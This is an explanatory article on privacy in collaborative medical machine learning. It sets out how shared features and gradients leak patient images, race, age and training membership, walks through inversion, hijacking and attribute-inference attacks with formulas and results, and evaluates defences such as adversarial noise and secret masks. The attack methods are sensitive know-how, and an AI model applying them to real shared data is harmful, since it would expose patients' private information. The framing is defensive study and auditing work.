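# Protecting Shared Features in Collaborative Learning: Adversarial Noise and Learned Representations Against Inference Attacks

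## What participants share and what it can reveal

In collaborative learning, several participants train or run one machine-learning model without pooling their raw data. The standard example is medicine, where one hospital rarely has enough patients, or varied enough ones, to train a diagnostic model that works well elsewhere, and privacy law and patient consent limit what it can share. So each participant keeps its records and sends out something computed from them, either a short numerical description of each record or a set of corrections to a common model. In 2022, Pati and colleagues used this approach across 71 institutions to train a model that outlines glioblastoma, a common and deadly brain tumour. According to *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists*, the model's outlines overlapped with the reference outlines about 25% more than those of the public model they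 had started from.

The numbers that leave the hospital still contain information about patients. Someone who receives them may be able to rebuild a scan or work out a patient's age. Some defences try to prevent this by adding a small amount of carefully chosen noise to the numbers before they are sent. Others train the network that produces the numbers to leave out private details. Both are meant to stop the attacker's model from working without breaking the diagnostic model.

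Suppose five hospitals each hold 10,000 chest X-rays, labeled with whether the patient had pneumonia, and want to train one shared model that predicts the label from the image.

### Networks, features and gradients

That model would be a neural network: a chain of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a table of adjustable numbers (the weights), applies some simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. Training needs a loss, a single number that is large when the predictions are wrong. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one per weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A training step moves every weight a little way against its slope:

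w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. One can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input or any vector in the middle of the network, as well as the weights, and both attacks and defences rely on these gradients.

The first part of a split network is an encoder, which turns an X-ray into a vector of features. Papers also call these features representations, embeddings, activations or smashed data. An X-ray scaled to 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 values. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) uses encoders that turn each X-ray into 512 or 768 numbers. A decoder turns features back into an image. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together so that the decoder's output matches the encoder's input. This training needs no labels. Because the features must hold enough information to reconstruct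 the image, they tend to be useful for many tasks, but they also make it easier for an attacker to recover the image.

### What leaves the hospital

Under feature sharing, participants publish the features themselves. Chen, Qiang and Ruan (2022), in *Adversarial Representation Sharing* (ARS), describe a version in which one hospital trains an autoencoder on its own scans and publishes the encoder. All five hospitals run their X-rays through this encoder, so each position in the feature vector has the same meaning everywhere, and each hospital publishes its vectors with their labels. Anyone who wants a pneumonia classifier can train one on the 50,000 published pairs. Someone with labels for another disease can later reuse the same vectors without the hospitals computing anything again. However, each hospital has released a vector and a label for every X-ray and cannot take them back.

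Split learning divides the network between the hospital and a server. In the version that Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues proposed in *Split learning for health* (2018), the hospital runs an X-ray through the layers up to a chosen cut layer and sends the resulting features and the label to the server. The server runs the remaining layers, computes the loss, updates its own weights and returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the features. The hospital uses that gradient to update its own layers, then sends the next batch. Because the hospital's layers keep changing, the server receives different features for the same X-ray on each pass through the data.

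If the label is itself sensitive, the hospital can keep the last few layers too. The server then sends its output back, and the hospital finishes the prediction and computes the loss locally. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this U-shaped arrangement doubles the traffic. Both forms of split learning are attractive mainly because the hospital needs little hardware. With 100 clients training a small image classifier, Vepakomma and colleagues put the computation at 0.15 teraflops per client, against 29.4 for federated learning.

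The same division can continue after training. In split inference, the hospital runs the encoder on a new X-ray on its own machine and sends out only the features. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* lists this among the ways to reduce privacy risk. It surely reduces the risk compared with sending the image, but how much is harder to say.

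Federated learning sends no per-patient vectors. Every hospital gets a full copy of the model, trains it on local X-rays and sends the server its new weights or gradients. The server averages the five copies, weighting each by its number of records (here a fifth apiece), and returns the average for the next round. An update usually blends many patients, but it is still computed from their scans, and Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025), in *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*, describe attackers who rebuild medical training images from it. The server also holds the complete model, whereas a split-learning server lacks the hospital's layers. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models*, count this difference in favour of split learning. Federated learning can also involve sending more data. If the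 model has 25 million weights and training takes 100 rounds, each hospital uploads 2.5 billion numbers, compared with under 8 million for sending its 10,000 vectors of 768 features once.

All five hospitals hold the same kind of data on different patients, which is called horizontal partition. In vertical partition, the participants hold different columns of data on the same patients. Vepakomma and colleagues give the example of a radiology centre with images and a pathology laboratory with test results for the same people. Each runs its own encoder, and the server concatenates the two feature vectors before processing them further. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) gives an example outside medicine, in which a bank and an online shop build a credit score together. Vertical partition is worse for privacy in one respect, because the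 two parties must match their records person by person before they start, so anything that leaks from a vector is already linked to an identifier.

### What an attacker can learn

Much of the work in this area assumes an honest-but-curious party, one that follows the protocol but tries to learn private information from what it receives. In the example, this party could be the server or any of the other four hospitals. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and Qu, 2025) contrasts such a party with a malicious server, which may tamper with the model it sends out.

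A reconstruction attack, which many papers call model inversion, rebuilds the input from the shared features or updates. In the hospitals' case, someone who received 768 numbers would end up with a recognisable chest X-ray. Although a chest X-ray shows no face, *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature* (2021) showed that a trained network can recover a patient's identity from one. An attacker could therefore look for the same patient in another dataset and collect the information filed there. The experiment used genuine X-rays, and a blurry reconstruction may well match less reliably.

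An attribute inference attack targets one private property, such as sex or age, and does not need the image. It can be very easy, even with linear classifiers, which are among the simplest. Askari and Golnari trained such classifiers on the features of chest X-rays and measured their performance by AUROC. For a two-way question, this is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). With features from RAD-DINO, an encoder specialised in radiology, the classifiers scored 1.00 for sex, 0.90 for age group and 0.78 for race. RAD-DINO's own training data included that X-ray collection, which may have inflated the scores, but on a second collection the classifiers still scored 1.00 for sex and 0.87 for age.

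Radiologists generally cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray, but Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, predicted self-reported race from whole X-ray images with scores of 0.91 to 0.99. They still reached 0.74 to 0.80 on noisy images. So a hospital could reveal its patients' race even though nobody on its staff can see it in the scans, and a recipient could sort patients by it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "property inference" only for facts about a whole training set, such as the share of patients with some trait, while Shabbir and colleagues use it for sensitive attributes in general.

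In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has a record tries to determine whether it was in a model's training set. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) gave the example of a model trained on patients with one disease, where learning that a patient's record was in the training set reveals that they have the disease. Models tend to be more confident about records from their training set, and by exploiting such differences the researchers inferred membership with over 70% accuracy on Texas hospital discharge data.

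A newer and more worrying audit, *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026), trained 200 models on each of seven medical datasets and measured how well an attacker could tell whether each patient's record was in the training data. The attack was nearly perfect for some patients, even where its average success across all patients was close to guessing. In TUM's *Study reveals privacy risks in medical AI* (2026), Knolle describes a possible harm in which an attacker finds a recovered cancer patient's record in the training set of a tumour model, an insurer learns of it, and the patient's premium goes up without explanation. Federated learning does not protect against this, because the attacker only has to query the finished model.

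Hiding attributes does not seem to hide membership. Askari and Golnari compared how strongly each patient's features revealed demographics with how exposed that patient was to membership inference. In all 72 tests on their main dataset, the association was statistically equivalent to zero. Erasing the demographic information that a linear classifier can read did not help either. For the leakiest model, the membership attack scored 0.907 before erasure and 0.913 after. A hospital therefore has to decide which of these attacks it is defending against.

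### Fooling the attacker's network

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, chosen to make a model fail. For a classifier f and an input x, the change is a vector r with

‖r‖ ≤ ε and f(x + r) ≠ f(x),

where ε, the noise bound, caps its size. To find r, one computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input and steps uphill, so that every value moves in the direction that does the most damage. Researchers know this mainly as a security flaw. But the attacker who wants the X-ray also depends on a network, a decoder or an attribute classifier, and the input to that network is the feature vector that the hospital sends. The hospital can therefore nudge the features in the direction that ruins the reconstruction, while keeping them close enough to the originals for the pneumonia classifier to work. It has no copy of the attacker's decoder, so it trains a substitute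 decoder of its own and relies on the fact that adversarial examples made for one model often fool another. An attacker who retrains on the noisy features is a harder case.

### Measuring what remains

Research in this area uses two quantities from information theory. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a value before anyone observes it, measured in bits. Mutual information is the amount by which observing one thing reduces the entropy of another. If half the patients are women, sex has an entropy of one bit. Features that fully determine a patient's sex share one bit of mutual information with it, and features that reveal nothing about it share none. The hospital wants its features to have high mutual information with the diagnosis and little with anything else. These quantities are very hard to compute for images, so researchers mostly run an attack and compare the rebuilt image with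 the original.

The plainest comparison is the mean squared error (MSE), the squared difference between the two images averaged over all pixels. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same number on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1/MSE).

An MSE of 0.002 gives a PSNR of 10 log₁₀(500), or about 27 dB. The typical pixel is off by 0.045, and the picture is easy to recognise. An MSE of 0.2 gives 10 log₁₀(5), or about 7 dB, with a typical error of 0.45. This is a very poor reconstruction, since an attacker who ignored the features and guessed mid-grey for every pixel would have an MSE of at most 0.25.

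MSE and PSNR treat every pixel separately. Shifting an image sideways by a few pixels can sharply increase the error, although a viewer sees the same picture. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and equals 1 for identical images. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) feeds both images to a network trained on image recognition and measures the distance between the resulting features, so identical images score 0. High MSE and LPIPS, and low PSNR and SSIM, mean a worse reconstruction and hence better protection.

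These measures can rank defences differently. On face photographs, the noise of Chen and colleagues, at a bound of 50, limited the attacker to a PSNR of 9.9 dB, compared with 12.3 and 15.4 dB for two rival methods. But its SSIM was 0.53, compared with 0.25 and 0.30 for the rivals, so it protected the faces least by that measure.

### The expensive alternatives

Cryptography offers much stronger protection. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, and secure multi-party computation lets the hospitals obtain a joint result while learning nothing else about one another's inputs. Accuracy stays high, but Li and colleagues rate the computational efficiency of both as low, and Chen and colleagues add that the cryptographic tools support only some operations, so parts of a network need workarounds. Neither method hides what the result itself reveals.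 Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise, scaled so that changing one record changes the distribution of outputs only slightly, and NIST notes that this limits the success of any membership attack. However, the noise can reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that one lightly noised version of differentially private training cut accuracy from 91.2% to 87.1%, while the average SSIM of images rebuilt from the updates fell only from 0.55 to 0.46. Obfuscation is faster but lacks differential privacy's guarantee. In ARS, a hospital trains one small decoder, runs ten gradient steps per scan on its own machines, and sends exactly as many numbers as it would without protection.

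## How attackers recover private information from unprotected features

Before the five hospitals choose a defence, they should write down what must stay hidden and from whom, then attack their own unprotected features. Some features are hard to invert even without protection, so a defence that protects only those adds nothing. Suppose the hospitals want to hide the X-ray images and the patients' race, but do not mind who learns the pneumonia labels.

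### Who might attack, and with what

The attacker could be the server, another hospital, or a thief who copies the database of features. Their capabilities depend largely on their access to the encoder. A white-box attacker has its weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can only query it, by feeding in images and recording the features. *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) adds a grey-box attacker, who also knows the encoder's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers). A query-free attacker sees only the features that arrive.

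The server may know the hospital's layers. Ryu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Can Differential Privacy Practically Protect Collaborative Deep Learning Inference for IoT?*, consider a cloud provider that trains the whole network, cuts it in two and gives the client its part. In ARS, one hospital publishes the encoder, so every other hospital has the weights, plus 10,000 X-rays of its own to practise on. That makes another hospital about the strongest attacker in this example. Someone who steals the encoder and downloads a public X-ray collection is nearly as strong.

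### Training a network to invert the encoder

The simplest attack needs only queries. The attacker collects images x₁ to xₘ, feeds each one to the encoder f, and trains a second network g to turn the features back into the image:

min over g of (1/m) Σ ‖g(f(xᵢ)) − xᵢ‖²

The attacker then feeds the victim's features to g and gets an image in a single pass. He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, call g an inverse network and use it to attack a classifier for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The classifier has six convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input.

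An attacker with other photographs from the same source rebuilt images almost perfectly from the first layer's features (SSIM 0.999). The score fell to 0.68 after the fourth layer and 0.22 after the sixth, and He and colleagues treat anything below 0.3 as unrecognisable. Having the classifier's own training photographs helped only at the sixth layer, where it raised the score to 0.31. An attacker who queried the network with random noise instead of photographs did just as well at the first layer, but scored only 0.29 after the fourth and 0.04 after the sixth. So if the hospitals share features from deep in a network, they should worry most about attackers who have their own X-rays.

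Researchers still use this attack to test defences. In *Guarding the Middle*, Zaland, Mistry and Bhuyan (2026) have a curious server carry it out in a U-shaped system. They assume the server knows the architecture of the client's first layers and has similar data. But their formula runs that data through the client's actual layers, so the server would also need the weights of those layers or a way to query the layers. *DiffusedSplitFed* (2026), which concerns medical images, trains its attackers on features from the first training round paired with the original images. Few real attackers would have such pairs, but a hospital does, so it can easily run this test on its own system.

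### Searching for an input with the same features

A white-box attacker needs no data at all. They start from a plain grey image, run it through the encoder, compare the result with the stolen features, and adjust the pixels by gradient descent until the two match. Many different images can have nearly the same features, and most of them look like static. He and colleagues therefore add a penalty on roughness:

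x* = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖² + λ · TV(x)

Here x₀ is the hidden image, x is the attacker's current guess, and TV is the total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. The weight λ must be larger for deep encoders because their features constrain the image less, so the attacker relies more on the assumption that real images are smooth. He et al. used 500 steps for shallow layers and 5,000 for deep ones. On CIFAR-10 the search scored 0.996, 0.69 and 0.16 after the first, fourth and sixth layers, close to the inverse network's scores except at the sixth layer.

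Smoothness is a crude description of a photograph, so later attackers start from a pretrained image generator instead, as *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) describes. Liu and colleagues list one such attack, GLASS, which searches the inputs of the generator StyleGAN so that every guess is a plausible picture. Newer attackers use diffusion models for the same purpose. Related searches recover training images from federated gradients and prompts from a language model's features.

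### Attacking an encoder without querying it

A split-learning server usually cannot feed its own images through the hospital's layers. It does hold the later layers, f₂, and can use them to build a stand-in. He and colleagues train a shadow encoder g so that g followed by f₂ gives the right labels for images the attacker already has:

min over g of (1/m) Σ CrossEntropy(f₂(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

The attacker then runs the search on g instead of f. After the first layer on CIFAR-10, the attack reached an SSIM of 0.91 when the attacker knew the architecture and had similar data, but only 0.16 when the architecture was unknown too. After the fourth layer, every version of the attack scored below 0.3.

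Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021), in *UnSplit*, dispense with the data as well. Their server knows only the architecture. It starts with random weights θ̃ for a clone f̃ of the hospital's layers, guesses an image x̃, and improves the two in turn:

x̃ ← argmin over x̃ of MSE(f̃(θ̃, x̃), f(θ, x)) + λ · TV(x̃)

θ̃ ← argmin over θ̃ of MSE(f̃(θ̃, x̃), f(θ, x))

Changing both in a single step often worked badly. The alternating version took one to five minutes per image on a personal computer. Its MSE on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.083 over six cut points. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, that is a PSNR of about 11 dB, which means the recovered images were rough likenesses at best.

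The clone may be the more valuable result for the attacker. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a clone of the client's first layer gave 97.5% accuracy, compared with 98% for the original model, but accuracy fell to 63% when the server had to copy six layers. Erdoğan and colleagues also attacked clients that keep the last layer to hide their labels. For a single training example, the server tries each possible label on a copy of that layer and picks the one whose gradients are closest to those the client sent. This recovered every label, so the U-shaped arrangement does not protect a diagnosis if the hospital keeps only one final layer.

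SDAR, a later attack introduced in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023), uses a better surrogate. It trains the surrogate on data similar to the client's and adds a penalty that pushes the surrogate's features to resemble the client's. According to *LightSplit* (2026), this is possible because the server's layers retain information about the private data from training alongside the real encoder. *CausShield* (2026) reports that many earlier surrogate attacks reconstructed images poorly when the network was split at a deep layer or the attacker's data differed from the victim's, and it counts SDAR among the attacks that do much better.

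Even SDAR does worse at deeper cuts, which suggests giving the client more layers. He et al. found that reconstruction quality drops especially sharply at the first fully connected layer, and they recommend keeping at least one such layer on the client. But these layers usually come last, so the client must first compute all the convolutional ones, which defeats much of the purpose of splitting the network.

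### When the server controls the training

So far the server has followed the protocol. In split learning, though, the hospital's encoder learns from whatever gradients the server returns, and the hospital has no easy way to check what they are for. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, exploit this with their feature-space hijacking attack. The malicious server drops the pneumonia task and trains the hospital's encoder to produce features that the server can already decode. It needs unlabelled images of the same general kind, X_pub, and three networks of its own: a pilot encoder f̃, a decoder f̃⁻¹ and a discriminator D. Whenever the hospital sends features of its private images X_priv, the server does the following:

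1. It trains the pilot and decoder together as an autoencoder, by minimising MSE(f̃⁻¹(f̃(X_pub)), X_pub).
2. It trains D to output a high probability for the pilot's features and a low one for the hospital's, by minimising log(1 − D(f̃(X_pub))) + log D(f(X_priv)).
3. It sends the hospital the gradient of log(1 − D(f(X_priv))). By following this gradient, the hospital's encoder learns to produce features that D mistakes for the pilot's.

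Eventually the two kinds of features overlap, and the decoder works on the hospital's features. The attack took about 1,000 rounds on digits and about 3,000 on celebrity faces. Splitting the network at a deeper layer mainly slowed the attack and hardly changed the final images. The public images did not have to match the private ones closely. Pasquini and colleagues used a public set of only 900 images to rebuild skin-lesion images from a separate, varied collection of 10,015.

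A hospital that monitors its own loss may not notice a hijacking attack, because the server can train a dummy network to send back convincing outputs. *SplitOut* (2023), which proposes outlier detection to catch such servers, found the same alignment step in every hijacking attack published by then. Hijacking requires live training, so it does not work on features that a hospital has already published from a fixed encoder. But preventing hijacking is not enough, because *LightSplit* reports that SDAR matches its reconstruction quality without breaking the protocol.

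Another hospital can also be the attacker. Pasquini and colleagues simulated ten honest clients and a malicious one, which trained an image generator using the shared model to score its images. The generator learned to produce typical examples of a chosen class. This is a serious leak for a face recogniser, where each class is one person, but a typical pneumonia X-ray would reveal much less about any one patient.

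### Predicting a single attribute

To infer an attribute s, such as race, an attacker takes records for which they already know it, runs them through the encoder, and trains a classifier h on the resulting pairs:

min over h of −Σ log p_h(sᵢ | f(xᵢ))

In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) inferred patients' ages from the features of a model that did not take age as an input. The model used the records of over 55,000 patients to predict whether each patient's Charlson index, an estimate of mortality, was above zero. From its last layer of features, a small network identified a patient's age band, out of nine, 32.5% of the time, against 16% for always guessing the most common band. The researchers also inferred race with 62% accuracy, against 43% for guessing, from the features of a model that predicts gender from faces. The accuracy was almost the same when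 they trained the gender model only on white faces, so features can reveal an attribute even when it does not vary in the training data.

These baselines matter because an attack with 90% accuracy does no better than always guessing the most common value if 90% of patients share it. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks, also calls for comparing attacks with proxies, which are other facts that predict the attribute. For instance, diagnoses vary with age, so an attacker who knew a patient's diagnoses could partly guess the age band without the shared features.

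The attacker's main obstacle is collecting pairs of features and private attributes. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that features alone are not enough to train the classifier. Another hospital with the encoder can make pairs from its own patients, whose race it has on file. A hijacking server can also replace its decoder with an attribute classifier, so that the victim's encoder learns to separate the groups. Pasquini and colleagues inferred gender from face features this way with over 90% accuracy.

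The hospitals can choose their tests according to what the attacker has:

| Attack | Access to the encoder | Data the attacker needs | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse network (He and colleagues) | Queries | Similar images, except at very shallow cuts | Image |
| Search with a smoothness penalty (He and colleagues) | Weights | None | Image |
| Shadow encoder (He and colleagues) | None, but holds the later layers | Similar images with labels | Image |
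| UnSplit (Erdoğan and colleagues) | Architecture only | None | Image and a copy of the encoder |
| Feature-space hijacking (Pasquini and colleagues) | Controls its training | Similar images, with the attribute if that is the target | Image or attribute |
| Attribute classifier (Song and Shmatikov) | Queries | Similar records with the attribute | Attribute |

If the hospitals publish their encoder, they should at least run the inverse network and the attribute classifier, using one hospital's data to attack another's.

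### Does sending less reveal less?

Clients often compress features to save bandwidth. One way is to keep only the largest few per cent, set the rest to zero, and send the positions and values of those that remain. Several researchers have suggested that making features sparse in this way also protects privacy, since fewer numbers leave the device. Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) tested this idea in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* by separating the positions from the values.

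They cut ResNet-18, a common image classifier, after the second of its four main stages. For a photograph of 64 by 64 pixels, the client's part produces 128 channels on an 8 by 8 grid, or 8,192 numbers. They kept the largest 409 (5%). In one test, the attacker received only a mask of ones and zeros marking the positions of the kept values. In another, the attacker received the real values, but at positions drawn at random for each image. If the leak came from the values, it would persist when they were scattered, and the mask alone would be nearly useless.

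For every variant, they trained an inverse network with the same main architecture and training budget. They tested on TinyImageNet, which has photographs in 200 classes, and FaceScrub, which has faces. For the faces, they also used the face-recognition network FaceNet to match each reconstruction to a person in a gallery of 211 people. The gallery held a different photograph of each person, and a random guess would be right 0.47% of the time.

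| What the client sends | Server's accuracy, photographs | SSIM, photographs | SSIM, faces | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 53.1% | 0.559 | 0.840 | 38.4% |
| Largest 5%, positions and values | 52.2% | 0.435 | 0.754 | 24.9% |
| Positions only | 49.8% | 0.428 | 0.751 | 24.5% |
| Values at random positions | 16.2% | 0.145 | 0.290 | 1.1% |
| Random positions only | 15.5% | 0.142 | 0.276 | 0.6% |

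Removing the values barely affected the attacker, but scattering them made the reconstruction no better than the average photograph, which scores about 0.144. To check whether the inverse network was simply unsuited to an unordered set of values, Hoefler and colleagues built two networks designed for such sets, with at least nine times as many parameters. These did no better. They also checked whether the face decoder had memorised people from its training set by repeating the test with people it had never seen. It still ranked the right person first 20.8% of the time, about 44 times the rate expected by chance.

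Positions alone reveal so much because each channel responds to some visual pattern. A position therefore records that this pattern was strong at that place in the picture, and 409 positions together make a rough sketch. Shuffling either the channels or the places reduced the SSIM to about 0.13, so the attacker needs both the channel and the place. The 409 positions take fewer than 300 bytes to send.

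Whether the positions looked safe depended on the attack. On faces, the white-box search recovered almost nothing from them (SSIM 0.076), while the inverse network reached 0.751. The search scored higher on scrambled positions than on real ones, which suggests that its objective is poorly suited to a mask of ones and zeros. A better-designed search might do well, but a hospital that audited its system with this one alone would have declared the positions safe. With only 100 photographs of its own, an attacker using the inverse network reached 0.173 on TinyImageNet, against 0.059 for the search.

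Compression therefore helps privacy a little, but much less than it reduces traffic. With 16 bits per value, keeping 5% of the features cuts traffic by about 93%, but the attacker still keeps about 70% of the improvement in SSIM over the average photograph. Sending only the positions of the top 2% reduces traffic to about a hundredth of the original, and the SSIM is still 0.349.

Any defence that encrypts or perturbs the values but sends the list of positions in the clear still leaks most of the private information. Hiding the positions is also difficult. If the client randomises them for every image, the server's accuracy collapses, as it did for the scattered values. If it uses the same positions for every image, they reveal nothing, but the values are then in known places and leak information instead. With fixed positions, the server's accuracy was also only 11% at 3.2 bits per feature,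 compared with 44% at 0.47 bits for input-dependent positions alone. Hoefler and colleagues deliberately left the server's layers unchanged, and retraining them might recover some of that accuracy.

The pattern held across four convolutional networks and four cut points. The study did not include transformers, the networks behind most language models, or medical images, so the hospitals would have to repeat the test on X-rays. They would also have reason to be wary of other kinds of compression. *LightSplit*, which proposes a compression method, warns that keeping the information the task needs may also keep enough for an attacker to train a surrogate encoder.

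## Adding adversarial noise to features before sharing them

In Adversarial Representation Sharing (ARS), the hospitals add adversarial noise to their vectors before publishing them. The pneumonia classifier then trains on the noisy vectors, so it can adapt to the noise. The defence depends on the attacker's decoder adapting less well.

### How ARS computes the noise

Once one hospital has published the shared encoder, every hospital does the following with its own X-rays:

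1. It runs each X-ray x through the encoder to get a feature vector z.
2. It trains a substitute decoder, SDec, to turn its own vectors back into X-rays. This is the inverse-network attack, which the hospital runs against itself.
3. For each X-ray, it computes the gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to the vector and moves every coordinate a fixed distance in the direction that raises the error. It repeats this n times.
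4. It publishes the resulting vector, ẑ, with the label.

The update in the third step is

ẑ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = ẑ⁽ᵗ⁾ + (ε/n) · sign(∇_z D(x, SDec(ẑ⁽ᵗ⁾))), starting from ẑ⁽¹⁾ = z.

D measures the difference between the real and the rebuilt image, and ε is the noise bound. The sign function turns each slope into +1, −1 or 0, so coordinates with nonzero slopes all move equally far, however steep the slope. With a bound of 50 and ten steps, each of these coordinates moves by 5 per step. A coordinate that starts at 120 and always has a positive slope ends at 170. If its slope turns negative for the last three steps, it ends at 140. Chen and colleagues prove that no coordinate can move by more than ε, but their proof does not limit what an attacker can recover.

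Noise that follows the gradient increases the reconstruction error far more than random noise of the same size. For a small change δ, the error changes by about Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the slope for coordinate i. Setting δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) makes every term positive. If 256 coordinates all have the same slope g, the total is 256εg. With random signs, most of the terms cancel, and the total is typically about 16εg. If the pneumonia classifier's slopes are unrelated to the decoder's, the noise affects the classifier much as random noise would. If the evidence of pneumonia is in the same coordinates as the rest of the anatomy, the noise will harm the classifier more.

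Chen and colleagues assume that a curious participant can query the encoder but does not know its weights, even though every hospital runs the encoder on its own machines. Not knowing the weights hardly weakens the attack, because the participant can train an inverse network using only queries.

### How small is the noise?

Chen and colleagues call the noise "imperceptible". Noise in a photograph is imperceptible if a person can't see a difference between the original and the altered version. Nobody looks at feature vectors, so here the word could only mean that the noise is small compared with the features, or that it barely affects the classifier.

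Their paper doesn't give the scale of the features, so a reader cannot check the first meaning. A shift of 50 would be minor for values in the thousands but would overwhelm values between 0 and 10. The bound also applies to each coordinate separately. With 256 coordinates, the example length Chen and colleagues use, the vector can move a Euclidean distance of up to 50 × √256 = 800. If the hospital freezes half the coordinates, as in a later version of the method, the limit is 50 × √128, or about 566.

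The control experiment replaced the adversarial noise with uniform random noise at the same bound of 50, which limited the attacker to a PSNR of 15.5 dB on faces. In a separate test on the same collection without noise, the attacker reached about 22.6 dB. The difference of around 7 dB is indirect evidence that random noise alone provides non-negligible protection.

The control is also a little unfair to random noise. If the random values were spread evenly between −50 and 50, their typical size was about 29 per coordinate, which gives a total length of about 460. Adversarial noise that pushes half the coordinates to the bound has a length of 566, so some of its advantage may come from its size. Adding or subtracting exactly 50 at random in the same half of the coordinates would have been a better comparison.

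### What ARS protected and what it cost

Chen and colleagues tested ARS with five participants sharing features of handwritten digits (MNIST) and three sharing features of celebrity faces (CelebA). Each participant had 10,000 images. The attackers trained on clean features and on their own vectors with added noise.

The digit classifier's accuracy fell from 97.2% without noise to 92.8% at a bound of 50 and 89.3% at the largest bound. The accuracy of the face classifier, which predicted the label "Male", fell from 93.7% to 88.3% and then 84.3%. At a bound of 50, the digit classifier made more than two and a half times as many errors as it did without noise, and the face classifier almost twice as many. Chen and colleagues describe the decline as slight, but these increases mean the noise is not imperceptible in the second sense either.

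The noise hurt the attacker much more. At a bound of 50, the rebuilt faces had lost most identifying features, and at 100 they were unrecognisable. The scores were less consistent. At 50, ARS beat its two rivals on PSNR but not on SSIM, perhaps because the noise ruined colours and brightness but left outlines intact. It was best on both measures only at 100, with a PSNR of 5.7 dB and an SSIM of 0.10. The rivals were an encoder that Xiao and colleagues trained against a simulated attacker in 2020 and a method based on sparse codes. Chen and colleagues seem to have taken the rivals' scores from the original papers, so the attackers may not have been equally strong.

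To test whether noisy vectors can still serve many tasks, Chen and colleagues trained classifiers for five facial attributes on features from the same encoder. At a noise bound of 50, accuracy ranged from 80.1% for high cheekbones to 90.0% for "Male". Accuracy did not fall steadily as the bound increased. For lipstick, it was 90.2% without noise, 80.6% at a bound of 25 and 86.7% at 50, while for high cheekbones it rose from 80.6% without noise to 84.2% at 25. More noise should not improve accuracy, so differences of a few points between settings probably mean little. Repeated runs would have shown how much the scores vary by chance.

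The noise reduced performance least in the vertical-partition test, which used census records with 133 columns. Up to three participants held different columns for the same people. Each participant trained its own encoder, added noise to the output and shared the result, and a classifier used the concatenated vectors to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. An attacker with 5,000 records with the same columns as the victim's tried to recover the victim's data.

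With three participants and a noise bound of 50, task accuracy fell only from 84.6% to 83.5%, while reconstruction accuracy fell from 97.5% to 36.1%. A bound of 10 gave much less protection, with reconstruction accuracy still at 84.7%. However, a single participant's columns already gave 78.9% accuracy on the income task, which therefore required little information from the shared features. The noise may reduce accuracy more for a pneumonia classifier that has to find a faint shadow in an X-ray.

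### Secret masks

An attacker who knows the method can add the same kind of noise to their own X-rays and train a decoder on the noisy vectors. To make this harder, Chen and colleagues give each participant a secret mask **m**, a random list of ones and zeros with one entry per coordinate:

ẑ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = ẑ⁽ᵗ⁾ + (ε/n) · sign(**m** · ∇_z D(x, SDec(ẑ⁽ᵗ⁾)))

A zero in the mask cancels the gradient for its coordinate, so the noise leaves that coordinate unchanged. If another hospital trains a model to remove noise made with its own mask, the model learns to undo the wrong pattern. Without masks, reconstructions of faces protected at a noise bound of 50 were blurred but still showed some private features.

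Chen and colleagues measured how the attacker's error on digits depends on the share of coordinates where the two masks agree:

| Agreement between masks | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, bound 50 | 0.119 | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.021 |
| Reconstruction error, bound 100 | 0.179 | 0.156 | 0.128 | 0.090 | 0.025 |

Two random masks agree on half their coordinates on average, so the realistic error at a noise bound of 50 is 0.082. If the errors are mean squared errors for pixels between 0 and 1, this corresponds to a PSNR of about 11 dB, compared with 17 dB for an attacker who knows the mask. Doubling the noise raises that attacker's error only from 0.021 to 0.025, so the security of ARS depends largely on keeping the mask secret.

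Chen and colleagues consider an attacker who tries random masks, trains a decoder for each and keeps the one that works best. The number of coordinates on which a random mask matches the real one follows a binomial distribution. For 256 coordinates, its mean is 128 and its standard deviation is 8, so a 75% match (192 coordinates) is eight standard deviations above the mean. The probability that a guess matches at least this well is about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶, so an attacker would need roughly four million billion guesses on average, which makes the attack impractical.

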